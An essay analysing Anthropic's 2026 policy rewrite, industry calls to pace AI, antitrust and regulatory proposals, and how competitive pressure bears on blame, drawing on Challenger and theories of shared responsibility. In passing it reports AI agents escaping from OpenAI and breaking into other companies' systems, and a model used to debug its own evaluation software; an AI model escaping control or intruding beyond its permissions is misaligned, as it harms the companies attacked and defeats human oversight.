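### Candour, or a standard relaxed too early

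Defenders can read version 3.0 as an honest admission. Anthropic had promised something it no longer thought wise to do, and it said so before the promise came due. It also committed to publishing uncomfortable facts about absolute risk, which a company hiding a retreat would be unlikely to do. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite resulted from more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

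The timing supports a less generous reading. Anthropic itself said that the situation it feared had not arisen. If a rival had been reckless, the exception in version 2 would already have allowed Anthropic to respond. The rewrite let Anthropic continue even when no rival had yet been reckless.

The old rules were becoming harder to satisfy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the policy's thresholds for AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals.

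This suggests that Anthropic's own rules were closer to constraining it than any reckless competitor was. It doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to get Opus 4.6 or its successor released. Karnofsky had been working on the change for much longer than two weeks, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the threshold did not require one. On the public evidence, Anthropic relaxed its standard openly and before competition had forced it to.

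If Anthropic had kept the old promise until a rival tested it, the company might have had to choose within days between stopping and breaking its word, while customers and investors pressed for an answer. Changing the rule in a calmer period let more people examine it. But the same reasoning would have supported using that period to define exactly what a rival must do before Anthropic could relax the rule, as OpenAI had tried to do.

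The case that commercial pressure drove the change would be much stronger if internal records showed that Anthropic's staff expected the old policy to block a particular model. The company's appeal to a collective action problem would be more convincing if the records showed that it had tried and failed to get its rivals to accept similar limits, because it would then have tested the claim that others would not follow.

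If Anthropic accepted a delay that lost it real business while a rival was close behind, or if its board or trust refused to approve a report that relied on marginal risk, that would suggest the company still means to stop when it should. If such reports were repeatedly approved and Anthropic moved its thresholds whenever a model came near them, that would suggest the opposite. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of an AI model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Version 3 leaves that decision mostly to Anthropic's judgment at the time, and a voluntary policy can't force the company to hold a model back.

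## What labs could do alone, together or through law: the 2026 calls to slow down

In April 2026, about two months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it still held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Its programme, Project Glasswing, offered the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software.

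A lab that says competition left it no choice is wrong to the extent that it had other options it could realistically have taken. In 2026 the labs slowed some of their work on their own, discussed slowing down together, and asked governments to make everyone slow down.

### What restraint cost Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Most customers had waited about two months for a model of this class.

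Anthropic probably gave up some sales, though outsiders can't tell how many. It doesn't seem to have fallen behind. In September Karpf described it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a lead over OpenAI. But a lab that was already behind might have risked more by waiting. The restriction also limited only who could use the model, so Anthropic could still use it to build the next one.

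In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

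A lab that does this gives up some secrecy and may be embarrassed, but it loses very little speed. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are severe. Without similar legal pressure, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading books. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one.

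The right to publish partly addresses Karpf's concern, because an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the public. But that right has limits, as METR found in October when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most informative. Evaluators who depend on a lab's invitation also can't order the lab to stop.

Anthropic's measures in November went further. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists them:

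- Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model in research meant to make its successors more capable.
- It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

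Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He said no incident had prompted the training delay, and noted that six weeks is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nonetheless rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the laws he proposed that day more than the delay, but they evidently didn't treat six weeks as a disaster. It is too early to say whether Anthropic will lose its position because of the delay.

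The pause on releases may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) relay a report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already thought the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If those employees were right, releasing the models was already an unattractive option.

The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a lab finishes a significantly better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 46 days to help build its successor. With a 60-day wait, a model could start helping with research only when its successor was finished, so the lab would always be using a model at least one generation old. The longer wait would slow the cycle of AI building AI much more, which is presumably why Anthropic doesn't want to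 adopt it alone.

OpenAI gave something up too. In September Altman said it wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf had faulted Amodei for not doing this. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead, so it still needed to impress investors.

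### The race to the top

Anthropic mainly defends its strategy by arguing that its good practices spread. In his November essay, Amodei says the "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving other labs commercial reasons to copy them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's best example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. His own account is the only evidence we have of how well this works, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates might say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

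Embedded evaluators are a better test of Anthropic's influence, because OpenAI responded in public. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same, so Anthropic's example clearly had some influence. But in Mowshowitz's view, the agreements OpenAI signed in November fell short of that promise.

Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension, has made many mistakes, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

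Mowshowitz picks up this last point, arguing that if Anthropic could improve the industry's standards from second place, it has less reason to accept the extra danger of being first. He thinks that by running both races, Anthropic encourages its rivals to join both. That might be worth it if Anthropic's own standards were high enough to make AI safe, but he considers them woefully inadequate.

Some of Anthropic's staff share that doubt. When Coxon resigned in September, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Axios reported that Hubinger, who publicly backed him but stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said the company wasn't clearly on track to have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

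Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This doesn't contradict Hubinger, since building AI safely may be possible even if nobody yet knows how. But the condition for stopping is very demanding, because a lab could go on for years without a plan and never conclude that a plan was impossible. It would be more useful for Anthropic to commit to what it will do if the plan isn't ready when the next model is.

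### Slowing down together

Lab employees had already asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the statement's website later listed 1,171.

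Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They have a large say in how fast their companies move, so the pressure they described on each lab was partly pressure they put on one another.

The statement asks for the means to slow down later, and its signers didn't all want to slow down now. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A lab could therefore keep speeding up for some time without contradicting the slowdown Ball described.

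The signatures still had some value. If the labs are in an assurance game, each needs to know that the others would also like to hold back. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish this common knowledge. He also wanted labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. Each lab would accept embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI could take over the entire internet.

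He also explained why he had not supported the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, since models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand, and that another year or two to study them could make a big difference.

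This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but researchers weren't the only people who could have used the time. Legislators could have written the laws that Amodei now says are missing, and governments could have trained inspectors. Neither task requires a powerful model. Amodei says slowing down now would give society more time to deliberate. His argument about 2023 also has nothing to do with competition, because if extra time was useless then, a pause would have made little sense even if every rival had offered to join it.

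The other labs responded to the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. The statements bound no one to a particular pace, but they made it harder for any of the four labs to say that its rivals would never consider slowing down.

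Under Amodei's proposal, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because he argued that Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If American labs are six to twelve months ahead, as he believes, together they could still spend several months on safety and stay in front.

### The antitrust obstacle

The labs say an agreement to do this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. If two carmakers agreed not to improve their engines for a year, buyers would lose the better engines that competition might have produced. An agreement between labs to improve AI more slowly looks similar.

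A concern for safety may not be enough to make such an agreement legal under the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that endangered the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that nobody could defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable.

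Much like the engineers, the labs argue that competition leads them to build dangerous products, so they should be free to agree to compete less. The Court accepted that some professional rules could help competition work properly, so the decision doesn't forbid every joint standard. Labs can probably share test methods or warn one another about dangerous behaviour, but a joint limit on how quickly their products improve would be much harder to defend.

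On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say these statements prove that the labs knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

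They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they hardly need to. But they have to prove an agreement. A lab's statement that a rival's essay is right is weak evidence of one. The weeks of joint work could be stronger evidence, depending on what the labs discussed.

Government permission could remove much of this risk if it took the right form. Amodei's waiver would only allow the labs to talk, and governments wouldn't have to take part. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would be quick, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like these four, as an exemption passed by Congress would. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one model, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement on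 the pace of AI. An American exemption wouldn't protect the labs in Europe, and the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes.

Some critics think the labs should get no antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told the labs to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel". He thought product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, would discipline them better. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks also told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it".

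That advice is hard to follow, because an agreement between rivals is what the four consumers are suing over. Sacks is more convincing when he says that each lab could slow down voluntarily. Antitrust law doesn't require any company to improve its products as fast as possible, so no lab can use it as an excuse for its own speed. It also doesn't prevent labs from asking for regulation together. The Supreme Court held in 1961, in a dispute between railroads and truckers, that companies don't break the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors.

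### Asking for a law

The September appeals led first to an accord rather than a law. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but said it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

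The accord may help if it leads labs to copy one another's precautions, but it could also give politicians a reason to do nothing more. Basu noted that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents broke into other companies' systems. Outside auditors might have made such warnings harder to dismiss, but the accord has no penalty for ignoring the auditors.

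Amodei had wanted more than this since at least June, when he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Amodei's November essay set out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

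| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishing regular Risk Reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block training, internal use or release | Allowing some outside tests, with no outside power to block |
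| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier lab | Working with its first embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Waiting 14 days |
| Pacing | Limits on training or deploying more capable models without matching gains in safety | Delaying its next model by at least six weeks |

Amodei has a good reason for wanting a law. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so Amodei also proposes tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft.

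Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry or its largest companies come to control regulation and use it for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market. Sacks's argument is about fixed costs, which big labs can absorb and small developers can't. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 20 percent at one earning $100 million.

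The objection would be strong against a law that covered every small custom model, the case Sacks emphasises. It is weaker against a law limited to the frontier, where companies already spend billions on training. It still applies there, because legislators would have to decide where the frontier ends, and a company about to cross that line would face the full cost. Safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, so people with no interest in protecting Anthropic could push to widen the law.

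Whether the speed limit would favour Anthropic depends on how Congress wrote it. If only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, most of the burden falls on whichever company is ahead, and its rivals get time to catch up. If every lab has to wait after every major model, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf argues more broadly that Amodei consistently asks for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests it already performs, and that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing law more aggressively.

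Karpf is right that Amodei shouldn't decide who sets the pace, but a proposal can be good for both the public and its author. We can tell by looking at the parts that would hurt the author, and government power to block Anthropic's own training could hurt it a great deal. Amodei also wrote in November that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies that complied should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points. Amodei's position was more demanding than the draft bill that had leaked from Anthropic a month earlier, which would have overridden many state laws, so legislators will need to watch which version the company's lobbyists support.

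On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything the Democrats passed, and that they were unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override the veto.

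### What a lab still owes after asking

Suppose a factory owner on a river thinks that everyone should stop dumping waste there, but that being the only one to buy the best filter would mean bankruptcy. The owner campaigns for a law requiring every factory to have one. Campaigning may be the most useful thing a single owner can do, but it doesn't excuse the owner from buying a cheaper filter in the meantime, and building a second waste pipe would be hard to reconcile with the campaign.

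A call for regulation is more persuasive when it comes from a leading lab, because legislators can't easily dismiss it as the complaint of a company that is losing. Asking for regulation is also the right kind of response to a collective action problem. A lab that truly couldn't slow down alone, and did everything it could to get a rule that applied to every lab, would have met a large part of its duty.

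Anthropic has met some of it. It took several steps before any law required them, and at least one rival promised to follow. But those steps also weaken the claim that it couldn't act alone. It held Mythos Preview back for two months and apparently kept its lead, and its shares rose when it announced the November delay. Anthropic hasn't found out how far it can hold back before doing so clearly harms it, because it has stopped well short of that point.

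In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved AI that could improve itself. Two months later, Amodei called the full form of that process dangerous and asked Congress to prevent it. Both statements could be sincere, since a company may want a rule against something it feels compelled to do. But the money Anthropic raised in between, and the spending it has promised, give it more reason to race if Congress does nothing.

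If Bores is right that OpenAI has worked against mandatory audits in several states, its call for shared limits is much less credible. A lab can fairly oppose a badly written bill, but it should say which version it would accept.

Congress may well pass nothing in 2027, so a lab that asks for rules should also say what it will do without them. Amodei thinks the law should make labs wait at least 60 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic waits 14. For the other 46 days, Anthropic exposes the public to a risk that he thinks the law should forbid. If it won't wait longer alone because it would lose too much, it should publish an estimate of that loss and let someone independent check it.

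## When pressure lessens blame, for NASA managers and AI executives

A lab that refuses to wait longer because it would lose too much is claiming that pressure left it no reasonable choice. Criminal courts hear a more extreme version of this claim. In 1976 four prisoners escaped from the jail in Washington, DC, and later said that fires, beatings and threats had driven them out. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that they could not use this as a defence, because they had stayed free for at least a month and offered no evidence of trying to surrender once the danger had passed.

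### Five questions about pressure

Lawyers distinguish two defences based on pressure. A defendant pleads duress when somebody's threats led to the crime, and necessity when circumstances forced a choice between two harms. Duress is usually an excuse, while necessity is usually a justification, because the defendant claims to have chosen the smaller harm. Neither fits commercial competition well. The Model Penal Code, an influential 1962 model for American criminal law, limits duress to threats of unlawful force, so an executive who broke the law to save market share couldn't plead it. Most of what labs do is legal anyway, but the limits on these defences suggest five questions that also help in judging moral blame.

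Pressure is a weaker excuse for people who helped create it. Under the Model Penal Code, people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where threats were likely can't plead duress. The House of Lords took a similar view in *R v Hasan* (2005), which concerned a man who had chosen to associate with violent criminals. Race pressure is therefore a weaker excuse for a founder who starts a company to beat Google than for an engineer who joins years later.

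Blame also depends on whether there were reasonable alternatives. The judges in *Bailey* said that both defences fail if the defendant had a lawful way to avoid the threatened harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies the same idea to officials who say "I had no choice". He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain didn't choose those options but still chose between them. Thompson adds that American regulators may have had to accept the risks of deepwater drilling, but could still have made the oil companies spend more on safety.

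Ignorance of the danger can excuse a person, but not if it was deliberate or careless. Thompson argues that failing to foresee a particular employee's mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known such mistakes were likely, for example because staff had strong reasons to finish quickly.

Whether pressure lessens blame depends partly on the evidence of what others would do. English courts generally require a defendant who pleads duress to have had good reason to believe the threat. Likewise, a lab that says its rivals will never slow down needs some grounds for the claim.

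Pressure lessens blame more when the person disclosed the trade-off and tried to change the conditions. The prisoners in *Bailey* lost partly because they did nothing to end their escape. Executives who feel trapped in a race can tell the people they endanger about the trade-off, and can support rules that would let everyone slow down.

Pressure can also reduce blame without removing it. In 1884 two shipwrecked English sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed and ate their dying cabin boy after nearly three weeks adrift. The court rejected their plea of necessity and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

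### Applying the questions

The table gives short answers for five groups. The last column concerns pressure only, since some of these people may have other excuses.

| Who | Helped create the pressure? | Had alternatives? | Knew the danger? | Evidence of what others would do? | Disclosed it and tried to change things? | How far pressure lessens blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle project managers | Little | Yes, a short delay | Partly | Good: NASA often postponed launches | No | Somewhat |
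| NASA's top officials | Yes | Yes, fewer flights | Knew of the strain, less about the joint | Good: earlier targets had moved | Little | A little |
| Lab chief executives | Yes, especially founders | Yes, short of stopping | Yes, by their own account | Strong that rivals would build, weak that they would refuse to slow together | Partly | A little for their pace, more for not stopping alone |
| Lab employees | Little, except senior staff | Usually, another job | Often | Strong that someone would replace them | Some did | A good deal for junior staff, much less for senior staff |
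| Governments | Partly | Yes, rules at home | Increasingly | Weak about China | A little | A little for not regulating, more for not halting alone |

The record of the Challenger launch is so full that we can judge the project managers fairly firmly. Lawrence Mulloy and George Hardy did not set the flight rate. But NASA had already postponed that flight several times in the previous week, so they had good reason to think it would accept another day's delay. The earlier delays may also have made them more impatient. Their best excuse is that they believed the joint would hold, but that excuse is about what they knew rather than the pressure they were under. The schedule may help explain why they demanded so much proof of danger, but it doesn't explain why Mulloy didn't tell the officials in charge of the launch about the argument.

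Pressure is a weaker excuse for NASA's top officials, because they had promised frequent flights and could have asked for fewer. They can still say that nobody told them how bad the joint was. This verdict is less certain. NASA had lowered its targets before without losing the programme, but we don't know how the White House would have reacted in 1985 if NASA had announced that 24 flights a year was impossible.

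Lab chief executives are the hardest group to judge together, because some founded their labs, others took over existing businesses, and their records on regulation differ. Competition fairly clearly doesn't fully excuse their pace, since labs delayed training and releases in 2026 without collapsing. It is much less clear how far competition excuses a lab for not stopping altogether, because no leading lab has tried. The heads of four labs publicly welcomed the idea of pacing in September 2026, so since then none of them has had much reason to assume that the others would reject a joint slowdown.

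Elon Musk's explanation for entering the race is a poor answer to these questions. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him. "You can either be a spectator or a participant," he said, and he preferred to participate. He also said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He may have been right that other companies would go ahead without him, but his explanation leaves out anything he might have done to change what they did.

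OpenAI's record shows why timing matters to the question about changing the conditions. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request counts in its favour, but it came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems.

Disclosure alone is also limited evidence of good conduct. Anthropic revealed in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. The forum post *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* compares this to the O-ring files. NASA too had carefully recorded the O-ring problem and kept flying. Anthropic deserves credit for telling outsiders, but they still can't do much about a risk they learn of this way.

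How much pressure excuses lab employees depends largely on their rank and circumstances. An Irish Times column (2024) on the political theorist Maeve McKeown quotes the view that people contribute to structural injustice unintentionally or under "social duress", and so shouldn't be blamed. This might apply to a junior engineer on an American H-1B work visa, who generally has 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job, but it hardly fits a senior researcher who could easily get a job at a rival lab. A researcher who has helped set the company's strategy should answer for it much as an executive does.

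Speaking out is also harder for some workers than for others. California's law protects certain whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, in part by removing contractors, and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. A contractor who stays silent about a danger therefore has a better excuse than a covered permanent employee.

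Governments have the most power to change the race, so pressure excuses them least where they could act alone. The United States can require outside audits of American labs whatever China does. Pressure is a better excuse for not ordering a complete halt, because a government could reasonably fear what a rival would do with the lead. This judgment is moderately firm, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone in office. A legislator who drafted a serious bill and lost the vote has a good defense that a president who vetoed such a bill could not use.

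### Where the comparison with NASA fails

The biggest difference in the labs' favour is that they can make the lesser-evil argument, that a more dangerous rival would go ahead if they stopped. NASA's managers couldn't argue this. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial satellites, but if NASA had grounded Challenger, nobody else would have flown the mission with worse O-rings. If a lab's estimates are sound, it may therefore be justified in carrying on where NASA plainly wasn't.

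AI leaders' own estimates of the danger count against them. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about one in 100. Managers who believed their own figure did not know how much danger they were accepting. Amodei, by contrast, has said there is a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares such numbers with the standard for bridges, which engineers try to build with less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

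Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times NASA's, though NASA's was for a single flight and Amodei's is a personal guess about a whole technology that many companies are building. Still, a leader who gives a figure like that can't plead ignorance. The same source suggests that some executives may not believe what they say about extinction. If so, they know less than they claim, but they have still heard the arguments and repeated them to investors, so their ignorance would be careless at best.

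The chief executive of an AI lab is more like NASA's administrators and the White House than like Mulloy, though people often compare lab leaders to managers at his level. A chief executive decides how much computing power to buy, when to raise money and how soon to release a model, whereas Mulloy inherited a launch rate, a budget and a standard for O-ring damage. His counterpart at a lab is someone like the head of a safety team who has to decide by Friday whether a model has passed its tests.

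The people at risk also differ in whether they consented. Challenger's crew had volunteered and knew that spaceflight was dangerous, although nobody had told them about the argument the night before over whether to launch. Most of the people a catastrophic AI could kill haven't agreed to the risk, and many have never used the technology. They may also benefit from it, for example through new medicines, in a way that few people benefited from one shuttle flight. But a possible benefit doesn't replace their consent, and a lab needs a better reason to put billions of strangers at risk than to endanger only its own staff.

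We know which warning about Challenger was correct because the shuttle exploded, whereas nobody yet knows which current warnings about AI are correct. It is therefore unfair to judge lab leaders as if a disaster had already happened, but we can still judge how they treat the risks they themselves describe.

### When many hands contribute

Hundreds of people contribute to decisions at both NASA and the labs, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Blaming only individuals may punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did.

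Thompson thinks we can often hold individuals responsible if we describe what happened precisely enough. No single person caused all of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, perhaps nobody at a lab is responsible for "the race", but somebody decided to give outside testers three days instead of three weeks.

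He admits that even after we have blamed each person for each mistake, the damage is far greater than those mistakes seem to account for. He proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design. After a failure, investigators should separate the individual errors from the structural faults, then name overseers to watch and correct the structure. If the same fault causes another disaster, everyone will know who was supposed to fix it.

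These overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and they need to know the organisation well. Thompson notes that the two needs conflict, because people learn how a place works by spending years there and making friends. The evaluators Anthropic has invited to work inside its offices will face this difficulty. They will probably notice more than a visitor with three days of access would, but they will also socialise with the people they are supposed to report, which could make them less independent.

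### Young's two kinds of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) used sweatshops to examine shared responsibility. She described factory owners who say they have little choice about wages or ventilation because competitors constantly undercut them and they are close to bankruptcy. Young took this claim seriously. Many small factories do have very little room to improve conditions, and the usual argument for having governments enforce labour standards is that decent employers then don't have to fear being undersold.

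Iris Marion Young distinguished two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, we blame or punish people who knowingly and voluntarily caused a harm. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past, and people can meet it only by acting together. For example, a shopper in Ohio who buys clothes made in Manila isn't to blame for a locked fire exit at the factory, but still has a reason to join a campaign about it.

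The model helps with AI because many people contribute to the race without steering it, including customers, pension funds that own shares, and engineers at chip companies. It makes little sense to call them all guilty. *Reconceiving Responsibility* (Godoy, 2013), a review of Young's later book, quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that "Where all are guilty, nobody is." According to the review, Young thought that how much each person should do depends on four things: their power, privilege, interest in change, and ability to act with others. A lab's chief executive has a great deal of all four.

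Critics object that Young excuses powerful people. If nobody is to blame for an unjust system, they argue, a company that profits from it and could change it has only failed to help as much as it could. Martha Nussbaum raised a version of this worry in her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argued that people who have a duty to change something and keep failing to do it have, at some point, done wrong and should feel guilty.

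In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, McKeown (2024) tries to repair the theory by dividing structural injustice into three types. In the pure type, nobody intends or can foresee the harm, and nobody has the power to fix it. In the avoidable type, powerful people can foresee the harm and could fix it, but don't. In the deliberate type, powerful people keep the harm going because they benefit from it. McKeown holds powerful people morally responsible in both the avoidable and the deliberate cases, and doubts that any pure cases exist.

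McKeown's categories help here, although she and Young were writing about systems that oppress particular groups, which isn't quite the same as a race that endangers everyone. The AI race can't be a pure case, because the heads of the labs have described its dangers in print and governments have the power to regulate it. It looks mostly avoidable. It would be deliberate where a company worked against common rules to keep an advantage, though that motive is hard to prove.

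Young's defenders can reply that she never gave up on blame. She wrote that factory bosses who break the law should be punished, and that American governments have no excuse for failing to enforce labour standards. She also thought that blame often backfires, because the people accused become defensive and blame someone else. AI executives who answer every criticism by mentioning China seem to react this way.

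The evidence on whether blame backfires is mixed. The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* argues that campaigners against sweatshops succeeded partly because they blamed Nike, which made customers who wore its shoes feel involved and want to do something. It also points out that blaming a factory owner for dangerous conditions does not clear the brands that demanded faster delivery at lower prices. We can therefore blame a chief executive for a reckless release and still ask investors, customers and legislators to help change the conditions that rewarded it.

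### "Everyone does it" in court

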